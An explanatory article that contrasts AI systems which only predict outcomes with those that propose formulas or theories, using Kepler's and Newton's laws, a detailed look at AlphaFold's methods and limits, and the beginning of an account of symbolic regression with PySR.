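# AI that proposes scientific theories and AI that only predicts outcomes

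## Predictions, laws and mechanisms

Scientists use machine learning, the fitting of adjustable computer models to data, for two different jobs. Some systems predict an outcome, such as next week's weather or the stability of a crystal that nobody has made yet. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for proteins, predicts their shapes. Other systems produce a statement that people can read and use to work out further consequences, such as a formula or a proposed cause. Symbolic regression programs, for example, search automatically for a formula that fits the data and is as simple as possible. Both kinds of system can be right about the same observations, but a scientist needs different things to check or rely on each.

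A *predictive model*, or predictor, maps inputs to outcomes, and its users judge it by how closely its outputs match what they observe. Before it runs, people choose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). A *phenomenological law* is a compact formula that relates observed quantities but does not specify what produces the relation. The usual example is Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit. A *mechanism* is the set of unobserved parts, forces or processes that produce the pattern. Gravity is the mechanism behind Kepler's law. A *theory* is an explicit statement of laws or mechanisms from which one can derive consequences beyond the data that suggested it.

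### Fitting and testing a network

Most of the predictors in the news are neural networks. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula is arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. These nonlinear functions let the whole formula fit curves.

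The weights start out random, so the network's outputs are useless at first. A training program takes an example with a known answer, measures the network's error, and calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this across the training data, often millions of times. The procedure never requires the weights to correspond to anything in nature.

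A large enough network can fit its training data almost perfectly by memorizing its peculiarities, including noise, so a small training error is little evidence that it will predict new cases well. Researchers therefore run a *held-out test*, in which they withhold some of the data during training and compare the trained model's predictions with it. The test's value depends on which data they withhold. If they choose the cases at random, the test measures how well the model predicts cases similar to its training data. A good score is then only weak evidence that the model will do well on *out-of-distribution* cases, which differ from the training data, for instance by falling outside its range.

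People call a model a *black box* when they can check its outputs but cannot follow its internal computation. A network's owner can print every weight, but the printout does not explain the computation in a way anyone can use. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, draw on the philosopher Emily Sullivan to say more exactly what is missing. A program that computes factorials is also a black box to most of the scientists who use it, but this doesn't trouble them, because different ways of writing it give the same correct answer. With a scientific predictor, it is uncertain whether the internal steps match anything that connects input to outcome in the world, a doubt Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

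### The length of Jupiter's year

Planetary orbits are simple enough to show all of this with a pocket calculator. An astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Suppose someone knows the distances and orbital periods of only the Earth (1 AU, 1 year) and Mars (1.524 AU, 1.881 years), and wants to know how long Jupiter, at 5.203 AU, takes to orbit the Sun.

A crude predictor is the straight line through the two known points, T = 1 + 1.681(a − 1), where *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun and *T* is the length of its year. In the same units, Kepler's third law is T² = a³. The table compares both with the observed periods from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) *Table* of solar-system planets.

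| Planet | Distance (AU) | Straight line (years) | Kepler's law (years) | Observed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | −0.03 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.53 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 8.07 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Neptune | 30.069 | 49.9 | 164.9 | 164.8 |

A straight line drawn through the orbital periods of Earth and Mars, plotted against their distances from the Sun, is never more than 2 percent off between the two planets. It would have passed a held-out test on asteroids orbiting in that gap. Out of distribution, it predicts a period about a third too short for Jupiter and a negative period for Mercury.

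Both formulas fit the Earth and Mars. So do endlessly many others, since one can add to the line a term c(a − 1)(a − 1.524), which is zero at both planets whatever number *c* stands for. Setting *c* to 1 moves Jupiter's year to 23.5; other choices give any value one likes. This is *underdetermination*: several formulas or mechanisms fit the available data equally well, and the data cannot settle which to use. Something else has to, and in a learning system that something is its *inductive bias*, the tendency to prefer some explanations or extrapolations over others. A preference for straight lines gives 8.1 years. A preference for pure powers of the distance gives an exponent of 1.50 from Mars alone, which is Kepler's law. Networks have such preferences as well, arising from their layout and from the training procedure, though they are harder to write down. (Kepler, who published the law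 in 1619, had six planets to work with and so a good deal less freedom.)

Kepler's formula, T² = a³ with T in years and a in AU, fits the planets but not Jupiter's moons. NASA's *Moons of Jupiter Lithograph* (2009) puts Callisto, the outermost of Jupiter's four large moons, 1,883,000 km from the planet, with an orbit of 16.689 days. For that distance, the formula gives an orbit of about half a day. The four moons do follow a rule of the same form, but T² divided by a³ is between 1,045 and 1,049 for them, compared with 1 for the planets. Kepler's formula does not explain this difference. Soper, in *Newton's Results for the orbits of the planets*, teaches the rule to astronomy students as one law with a different constant for Jupiter's moons.

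Newton's theory does. Take a circular orbit, for simplicity. A body of mass *m* going round at distance *a* in time *T* needs an inward pull of 4π²ma/T². Gravity supplies GMm/a², where *M* is the mass of the body at the centre and *G* is a constant of nature. Set the two equal, and *m* drops out:

T² = 4π²a³/GM

The constant in Kepler's law is therefore 4π²/GM, where M is the mass of the central body. It is about 1,047 times larger for Jupiter's moons than for the planets because Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Newton compared the masses of planets this way in Book III of the *Principia* (1687), and the third edition gives Jupiter's mass as 1/1,067 of the Sun's, within 2 percent of the modern figure. Calculating the Sun's mass in kilograms also requires *G*, which physicists could not determine until Henry Cavendish made his laboratory measurements in 1798. Combining *G* with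 the Earth's distance from the Sun and the length of its year gives a solar mass of roughly 2 × 10³⁰ kg.

Newton's estimate for the Earth was less accurate. He put its mass at 1/169,282 of the Sun's, almost twice the true proportion, but his derivation helps locate the error. The *Principia* states that the estimate varies with the cube of the solar parallax, the small angle from which astronomers worked out the Sun's distance. The value then in use was too large. A straight line that is off by a third for Jupiter gives no comparable indication of which input to distrust.

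Newton's theory corrects Kepler's laws as well as explaining them, and the correction accounts for the last digit in the table. Jupiter also pulls on the Sun, so the exact formula contains the sum of the two masses. UW-Stevens Point's *Measuring the Mass of Jupiter Lab* gives it as (M₁ + M₂)P² = a³, where *P* is the period and M₁ and M₂ are in solar masses. Including Jupiter's mass, a thousandth of the Sun's, changes Kepler's 11.87 years to 11.86. Newton also deduced that Jupiter and Saturn must disturb each other's motion when they pass, so Kepler's laws cannot be exactly true.

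A mechanism also allows tests on quite different data. Newton calculated from the Moon's orbit that it falls about 15 Paris feet toward the Earth in one minute, measured from the straight path it would otherwise take. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it is 60 × 60 times stronger at the Earth's surface, and a stone there should fall the same 15 feet in one second. Christiaan Huygens's pendulum measurements gave 15 feet and an inch for the stone, and Newton's more careful calculation gave the same distance for the Moon. A curve fitted to planetary data, however closely, would have given no reason to check it against a pendulum in Paris.

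### Matters of degree

The terms "prediction", "law" and "mechanism" do not sort AI systems neatly. Theories also predict, and astronomers use Newton's for little else. Theories also leave things unexplained. Newton gave the force law for gravity but declined to say what causes it. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and for nearly seventy years nobody had a correct explanation of it, so in that respect it was no better than the output of a neural network. Kepler did propose a mechanism, in which magnetic fibres from the Sun push the planets along, but it was wrong, so including a mechanism does not guarantee a correct explanation. The formula's advantage over a network was that people could read it, try it on another system and find out exactly how it failed there.

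Kaiser and colleagues try to measure the intelligibility of formulas and networks on one scale. The score is 1 minus the ratio of empirical constants (numbers that must be measured or fitted) to variables that stand for things in the world. Newton's second law, F = ma, has no such constants and scores 1. The law of gravitation has four variables and the constant *G*, and scores 3/4. AlphaFold 2 scores around −2,000, even though they count each layer's whole block of weights as a single constant. A network with few layers that relates many variables can score close to the textbook equations.

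The scale is useful for showing that there is no sharp line, but it measures only compactness. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, scores 1/2. E = mc² gets the same score, even though it is a consequence of relativity and Moore's law is a trend in an industry's output.

### Three stages, and a claim that AI has reversed them

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, use these distinctions to outline the history of physics in three stages. The first is pattern prediction. Mayan astronomers forecast events in the sky from cycles and correlations, and Greek astronomers used the Metonic cycle, the near-match between 19 years and 235 lunar months. Neither used mathematical laws of motion. The second stage is phenomenological laws, such as Kepler's and, much later, Max Planck's early formula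 for the radiation of hot bodies, which fitted the data before anyone had principles to explain it. The third is principle-based theory, in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and others set out general principles and deduced particular laws from them.

The paper argues that AI's most visible successes have come in the reverse order. The early landmarks, BACON in the 1970s and later Eureqa and SINDy, extracted equations from data, as Kepler did. The recent ones are AlphaFold, the weather forecaster GraphCast and GNoME, which predicts whether crystals are stable. These are extremely accurate but contain no explicit laws, and in that sense the paper places them nearer to the Mayan calendar. As of July 2026, according to the paper, no AI system had reached the final stage by making a discovery in physics through a new principle or a new mathematical framework. The paper does not attribute this to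 a lack of creativity, and cites AI's recent results in pure mathematics as evidence against that explanation. It argues that the scarce skill is judging which of many new ideas will be worth the work.

Shalyt and colleagues say the reversal reflects what people have chosen to build and reward, and is neither a law of AI development nor a chronology of network designs. Their account of human science is also approximate. Ptolemy had principles about the perfection of circular motion, and Kepler regarded his planetary laws as physics and would have resented hearing them called phenomenological. Maxwell used imaginary mechanical vortices to reach the equations of electromagnetism, then dropped the vortices. Shalyt and colleagues answer that the scientists' own views of their work matter less than whether a result compressed more phenomena into a simpler structure.

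That answer is reasonable for the human side. The AI side seems weaker because Shalyt and colleagues rely on selected examples and offer no count of systems or papers. Earlier decades also produced predictive systems. King's survey includes machine-learning work from 1987 that predicted local protein structure from sequence, and statistical models from the 1990s that related a molecule's structure to its biological activity. AI is also still used to find formulas. Shalyt and colleagues cite physics papers from 2026 in which language models helped to find exact expressions for scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate the odds of different outcomes when particles collide. Many systems also fall between the stages. In a physics-informed neural network, for example, researchers add a term to the training error that penalizes violations of a known equation, so the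 network makes predictions using a theory that people supplied. The claim is most defensible as a description of which successes have drawn the most attention since about 2020.

The authors themselves raise another difficulty. AlphaFold belongs to biology and GNoME to materials science, but the authors compare them mostly with the history of fundamental physics, where simple laws have been unusually easy to find. One reason may be that effects at different scales often separate there, so one can calculate Jupiter's orbit while ignoring its storms. In much of chemistry, biology and the physics of solids, they don't separate, and accurate prediction without explanation "may in fact be the best one can hope for". The authors leave open whether protein folding has no compact formula or has one that nobody has found yet.

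## AlphaFold: a predictor of protein structure

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, drawn from about twenty kinds, and a gene specifies their order. Most chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. So for decades they have tried to calculate the shape from the sequence.

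Calculating a protein's shape from physics was too hard, even though atoms attract and repel one another by known rules and a chain generally settles into a shape with low energy. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using statistics from evolution instead. Two amino acids that are far apart along the chain may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may work properly only if the other becomes smaller, so amino acids that touch tend to vary together across thousands of species. The converse also holds well enough to be useful. About 98 percent of pairs that vary together are close in space, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026).

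### From a sequence to coordinates

AlphaFold 2 combines this evolutionary evidence with a neural network of about 93 million weights. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes how the system uses a protein's sequence to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

A program first searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*, with one row per relative and one column per position in the chain. If researchers have already measured the shape of a similar protein, the program can add that shape as a template.

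The network turns these inputs into two arrays of numbers. One has an entry for each position in each aligned sequence. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for each pair of positions in the target protein and gradually accumulates information about the distance between them. A stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer updates both arrays and passes information between them. For instance, if two columns of the alignment vary together, the entry for that pair of positions can change.

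Distances also constrain one another. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair of amino acids using the entries that link each of the two to all the other amino acids. This design makes geometrically possible answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

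The structure module, which consists of eight more blocks, converts the arrays into coordinates by moving and rotating the amino acids into place. The program then feeds its results back in and repeats the calculation, three times in the standard setup that Jumper and colleagues show.

The network also estimates its own error. In training, DeepMind compared each predicted structure with the measured one and calculated, for every amino acid, how many of the distances to its neighbours were right within set tolerances. The network learned to predict this score, and its prediction, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone of the chain is usually right, though the side chains that stick out from it may be somewhat misplaced. Above 90, the predicted structure is very likely to agree closely with experiment.

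The measured structures in the training data came from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. DeepMind also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the alignments and to reproduce AlphaFold's own predictions for sequences whose structures nobody had measured. DeepMind built some geometric and chemical constraints into the network and its training, but AlphaFold doesn't calculate forces or retrace the path by which a real chain folds. It is a predictor in the same sense as the straight line through Earth and Mars, though a much better one.

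### What AlphaFold 3 changed

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method to complexes that contain DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 relies less on evolutionary data. According to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*, it processes the alignment in only four blocks and replaces the Evoformer with a simpler module, the Pairformer. A diffusion model produces the coordinates by starting with atoms in random positions and removing the randomness in steps. Because it works on atoms directly, it needs no special rules for amino acids and can handle almost any molecule.

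Co-folding predicts the structure of a protein together with its *ligand*, the small molecule that binds to it. Docking, the older method, starts from a given protein structure and uses approximate physics to find where the ligand fits. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a standard benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, and the best earlier neural network placed 38 percent. When researchers also supplied the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached 93 percent and the physics-based docking program AutoDock Vina reached about 60 percent.

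### Blind contests and the confidence score

Biologists came to trust AlphaFold mainly because of its results in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years, the organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. This is an especially strict held-out test because the entrants cannot have trained on unpublished measurements.

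The first AlphaFold won the CASP contest in 2018. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on CASP's summed measure of accuracy, against 92.1 for the runner-up. The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that it predicted 70 of the nearly 100 structures about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest, on a large sample of structures that laboratories deposited in the PDB after its training data ended.

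By 2024 the original problem was close to solved. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that no team-wide failure occurred on the fold of any single domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit. Progress on other problems had slowed, however, and CASP (2026) says the 2024 results suggest a "performance plateau". For the 2026 round, the organizers looked for proteins that existing programs would model poorly. Their call for targets gave the rule of thumb that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 models it well. They asked for antibodies bound to their targets, which they call a major failure area for deep learning, as well as ligands, RNA without known relatives, and proteins with several shapes.

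Part-way through the season, CASP listed 269 registered groups. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their outputs. The rankings don't show how close the winners' predictions came to the measured structures, and the harder targets make the round difficult to compare with 2020.

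The confidence score has also done well in these contests. CASP calls teams' accuracy estimates for their own protein structures consistently reliable. Scores for the interface between two proteins need more careful interpretation, because a score of 0.8, for example, does not mean an 80 percent chance of being right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) corrects for this after prediction by fitting a curve that converts the scores into probabilities of reaching a given quality.

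### A billion structures

The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, which the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs with Google DeepMind, offers more than 260 million predicted structures for free. In September 2026 it added thousands of complexes from viruses that matter to human health. A larger collection had appeared in May. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, used its open-source program ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures, many for proteins from soil and ocean microbes that biologists know only from their DNA. ESMFold2 uses a language model trained on billions of protein sequences, and in Biohub's tests it beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting protein complexes. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well it does on proteins very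 unlike known ones, since the first ESMFold was not especially good at those.

Google DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members moved to other projects or to the drug company Isomorphic Labs, and that others left, including John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Moult was not surprised, because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test and had passed it. He added that how proteins change shape, and how other molecules bind to them, "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

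### Proteins altered on purpose

AlphaFold's good record at CASP has two possible explanations. The network might have learned something close to the physics of folding, or it might recognize which known family of shapes a protein belongs to and adjust the details. Both methods tend to give the same answer for natural proteins, because evolution has already discarded most chains that don't fold. CASP results therefore don't show which method the network uses. Researchers can test this by altering a protein so that it should fold differently according to physics, but would still be expected to keep its old structure based on its relatives.

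Masters and colleagues did this with binding sites. They started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in the enzyme's pocket. Four co-folding programs (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) all put ATP in roughly the right place in the natural enzyme, and AlphaFold 3 was accurate to within 0.2 Å.

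The researchers then changed every amino acid in the binding site to glycine, the smallest one, which removed all the side chains that had held the ATP. All four programs still predicted that the ATP would bind in the same way. Next they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have pushed the ATP out. Some programs shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. A third set of changes gave the pocket a different shape and chemistry, and the ATP stayed where it was.

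CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another enzyme, MEK1, with an inhibitor absent from that data. Three of the four programs again put the ligand in almost the same place after the alterations. (RoseTTAFold All-Atom had not placed it correctly to begin with.) They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Where its confidence score was above 80, it placed 78 percent of ligands within 2 Å of the measured position in the natural protein, and between 42 and 52 percent after the alterations had removed the binding site's original chemistry. The alterations therefore had some effect, but much less than they should have if they prevented binding. The share of ligands that stayed in place depended little on the confidence score.

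When the researchers altered the ligand instead, the results were more mixed. They added methyl groups to a sugar, one at a time, which made it bulkier and removed the hydrogen bonds that held it. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl group, AlphaFold 3 did so gradually, and Boltz-1 barely moved it.

There are two reasons for caution. First, nobody measured the altered complexes, so the expected answers come from chemical reasoning, which looks safe with eleven phenylalanine rings in the pocket. Second, a co-folding program has to give coordinates for every molecule in its input, so it can't output "does not bind". It can only move the ligand elsewhere or lower its confidence.

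In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered 200 whole proteins by replacing 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70 percent of their amino acids. They chose disruptive substitutions, such as large water-loving amino acids in place of small oily ones, and concentrated them in the middle of the chain. They used the TM-score to compare AlphaFold 3's predictions before and after the changes. The score is 1 for identical structures and generally above 0.5 for structures with the same overall fold.

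AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40 percent of their amino acids replaced. Deleting 10 percent of the chain also left most of these predictions unchanged. Predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half of the interfaces changed substantially after 20 percent replacement. At that level, the model's overall confidence score averaged 0.62, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a high-confidence prediction.

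Some of this stability is realistic. Natural relatives often share a fold even when most of their amino acids differ, but those differences have survived natural selection, whereas Feldman and colleagues chose replacements meant to do damage. They also ran the first ESMFold, which does not use alignments, and its predictions changed after far fewer replacements. With 40 percent of its amino acids replaced, one protein had a TM-score of 0.75 in AlphaFold 3 and 0.29 in ESMFold. ESMFold is therefore more sensitive to the sequence, but only experiments on the mutants could show whether its new structures are right.

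The mutation study also weakens the case for relying on the confidence score for proteins unlike those in the training data. When AlphaFold 3 produced several candidate structures, its confidence measures identified the most accurate one at most 35 percent of the time. This matters little when the candidates are nearly identical. A more serious problem is that the scores tracked the quality of the best matching structure in the training set. The confidence score is itself a prediction that the network learned from natural proteins, so the score and the predicted structure can both be wrong when a protein differs from them.

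### Proteins with two shapes

Fold-switching proteins provide a test in which experimenters know the right answer. These proteins change between two very different structures, often in response to what they bind. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, is a bundle of helices in one state and a sheet of flat strands in the other. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4 to 5 percent of proteins switch folds.

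For proteins that switch between two shapes, AlphaFold usually predicts one shape and misses the other. Lee and Porter describe a benchmark in which researchers generated about 300,000 structures for 92 of these fold-switching proteins, using several versions of AlphaFold and several ways of varying the alignment. Although both shapes of each protein were in the training data, AlphaFold produced the alternative shape for only 35 percent of the proteins. When the alternative shape was not in the training data, AlphaFold produced it for one out of seven proteins, a small sample but consistent with the first result.

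Bryant and Noé tested the role of memory more directly by retraining AlphaFold 2's architecture on data that excluded the alternative shapes. Their version, CFold, still predicted 57 percent of the alternative shapes correctly, so the architecture can do more than recall shapes it was trained on. CFold succeeded on small and moderate movements, such as two domains shifting relative to each other, but failed systematically on fold-switching proteins.

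The interpretation is disputed. Wayment-Steele and colleagues sorted the relatives of RfaH and another protein, Mad2, into groups of similar sequences and gave AlphaFold 2 one group at a time. For 12 of the 345 groups, AlphaFold 2 reliably predicted structures that matched experiment, and together these structures included both shapes of each protein. Shuffling the columns of the alignments, which should destroy the evidence of amino acids varying together, made these matches less common. The researchers concluded that AlphaFold was using that evidence to find the second shape.

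Lee and Porter gave the same twelve groups to CFold, which had never trained on the alternative shapes, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched experiment. They conclude that AlphaFold can predict a second shape only if it has already encountered it. CFold was trained separately and might have failed for other reasons, but it did predict the main shape of several fold-switching proteins. Both findings can be true if the alignment helps select among shapes the network has stored.

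### Evidence from inside the networks

AlphaFold succeeds with unfamiliar proteins, which memory alone would not explain. For *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) assembled 400 proteins published after AlphaFold 3's training data ended, half of them without close relatives in the training set. The structural information in the network's internal arrays was about equally good for both halves. Removing the alignments did far more harm than the lack of close relatives in training, lowering the average TM-score from 0.94 to 0.54. A few very distant relatives were enough to stabilize these arrays again. Feldman and Skolnick liken AlphaFold 3 to an advanced program for fold recognition, which identifies which known type of structure a sequence has.

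Other researchers have found signs of something more physical. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) copied internal numbers from a network's run on one protein into its run on another. They used ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. When the first protein contained a hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn) and the second a helix, the copied numbers often produced a hairpin in place of the helix. About 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts in both directions succeeded. The numbers that encode the sequence had this effect only in the early blocks. The pair representation had it mostly in later blocks, except in Boltz-1, where it had it across most of the network.

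Lu and colleagues then looked for a representation of electric charge. They averaged the internal numbers for positively charged amino acids and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones. This gave them a "charge direction" that they could add or subtract without changing the protein's sequence. Opposite charges can hold a hairpin's strands together, and giving two neighbouring helices opposite charges sometimes turned them into a hairpin. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 Å apart in ESMFold. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects. So these networks contain a usable approximation of attraction and repulsion, at least for small pieces of structure.

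In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) damaged the network in a controlled way. Mehta slightly smoothed the weights in the Evoformer and shrank them, starting with the first block and gradually including more. As the damage increased, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and well-studied protein, unfolded in the same order that chemists see in the real protein. Random noise of the same size produced only broken chains.

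The result is striking, though it comes from one protein and from runs with a deliberately shallow alignment. The contacts that hold a protein together most firmly may also be the ones evolution has preserved most strictly. If so, evolutionary statistics could produce the same order without any information about energy. Mehta's other two proteins show AlphaFold 2's limits. None of its five trained versions produced the missing shape of KaiB, which switches folds. For alpha-synuclein, which has no fixed shape, the five versions gave five different sets of structures.

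Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, point out that fold recognition and physics need not exclude each other. For the physical view, they cite Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), who found that AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates can rank candidate structures by their closeness to the true one, much as an energy function would. Khire and colleagues decoded distances from OpenFold's pair representation and tracked violations of the triangle rule (the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus that from B to C). Violations fell, rose, then fell again, and during the rise the network depended heavily on the part that processes the alignment. They suggest that the network alternates between matching evolutionary evidence and correcting the geometry.

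That picture would explain most of the results. Evolutionary evidence would determine the overall fold, and learned regularities about charge, packing and distance would fill in the details. A heavily mutated protein may still match the alignment of its natural relatives, so the model would keep predicting the old fold even when the details no longer support it. This remains a hypothesis, partly because most of the mutation tests used AlphaFold 3, which Lu and colleagues did not study. General-purpose AI agents show a similar dependence. In Zheng and colleagues' *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026), coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without them.

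### A test on a drug target

Drug designers make hundreds of variations on a few molecules and want to know how each one sits in the protein. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested whether co-folding programs could predict this for Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. They had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, of which 489 were clear enough to use. They gave three co-folding programs the protein's sequence and each ligand's chemical formula. For comparison, they ran the docking program DOCK3.7 with a measured structure of Mac1.

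| Program | Ligand in the right area | Ligand within 2 Å of experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

AlphaFold 3's errors were not meaningfully related to a ligand's similarity to its closest match in the training data, which counts against simple memorization of ligands. But the test covers new molecules in a known pocket of Mac1. Up to 326 of the group's earlier molecules were in public databases before the programs' training data ended, and all the new ligands bind in the same active site.

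The programs did badly when the pocket changed shape. In 19 of the experimental structures, the ligand had twisted part of the protein's backbone, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the twist in 4. In another 20, a loop had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these changes. It still usually put the ligand in the right place, which suggests to Kim and colleagues that the programs have learned particular patterns of interaction and no deeper physics.

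AlphaFold 3's confidence score for the ligand helped identify correct placements but was far from decisive. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect placement, the correct one would score higher about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score was less useful for predicting whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues rescored molecules that docking had picked out for three other proteins, with between 500 and 1,500 laboratory-tested molecules per protein. AlphaFold 3's confidence separated the real ligands from the molecules that did not bind less well than either the docking scores or Boltz-2's separate estimate of binding strength.

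More such tests are becoming possible. In August 2026, for example, OpenBind released 717 new ligand-bound structures and its own co-folding program (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

### Uses that the tests support

The blind tests justify using AlphaFold's structure as a working model for a natural, single-chain protein with known relatives and a high pLDDT. The tests included proteins of this kind, so biologists can use the structure to plan experiments or look for molecules that might bind to the protein without understanding how the network works. Kim and colleagues cite earlier searches in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new ligands, of about the same quality, as measured structures did.

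Predicted ligand positions in a well-studied pocket are less reliable. Based on the Mac1 figures, roughly three in ten would be wrong, so a chemist should confirm the important ones with X-ray crystallography before relying on them.

The blind tests give little support for treating an unchanged prediction as evidence that a mutation is harmless, or a confidently placed ligand as evidence that it binds. A single predicted shape also can't show that a protein has only one. These uses depend on how the predicted structure responds to a change, which CASP's tests on natural single chains did not measure. The results for altered proteins and fold-switchers suggest that predictions often don't change when they should, and that the confidence score won't reliably reveal this.

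Protein design falls in between, since designers want sequences that evolution never produced. Feldman and colleagues cite designs that looked well folded in AlphaFold-based software but failed in the laboratory. But Biohub used ESMFold2 to design antibodies and other proteins that bind to disease targets, then made and tested them. Callaway and Naddaf report that a high proportion worked.

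## Symbolic regression: searching for a formula that fits the data

Symbolic regression, like AlphaFold, starts from examples with known answers, but it outputs a formula, preferably a short one. In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of the formula in advance, such as a straight line, and the computer only works out the numbers. A symbolic regression program searches for the form as well.

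Take a pendulum made of a weight on a stiff rod. When someone pulls it aside by an angle θ, gravity pushes it back toward the bottom, and the push, as a fraction of the weight, is sin θ. Suppose a program has only a table of angles and pushes and must find this rule. (The angles are in radians. One radian is about 57 degrees.)

### Breeding formulas

Most programs store a formula as a tree. The tree for θ − θ³/6 has a minus sign at the top with two branches. One branch ends in θ. The other leads to a division sign, which has a power sign on its left branch and 6 on its right. The power sign branches to θ and 3. The tree has seven nodes, and changing any of them gives a different formula.

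The program can't try every tree. Ten uses of +, −, × and ÷ on three variables already allow about 3 × 10¹⁵ trees, though many are equivalent, and constants add infinitely many more. So most programs imitate breeding. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how the open-source program PySR does it. With the settings in the paper, PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random three-node formulas, and then repeats this cycle:

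1. It draws 12 formulas from a population and compares their errors on the data. The best one wins 90 percent of the time. Otherwise the next best gets the same chance, and so on.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for instance by turning a plus into a times, changing a constant, or adding or deleting a branch. In about one round in a hundred, it picks two winners and exchanges branches between them, which is called crossover.
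3. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one instead could let an early success take over too soon.
4. After 300,000 such rounds, the program simplifies the formulas by algebra and adjusts their constants with a standard numerical optimizer.
5. Some formulas migrate between populations.

Adjusting the constants can keep the search from discarding a useful formula. Suppose mutation produces θ − cθ³ with *c* equal to 1. At 0.2 radians, this formula's error is five times that of plain θ, so without adjustment the search would probably discard it. Once the optimizer changes *c* to about 1/6, the formula becomes very accurate.

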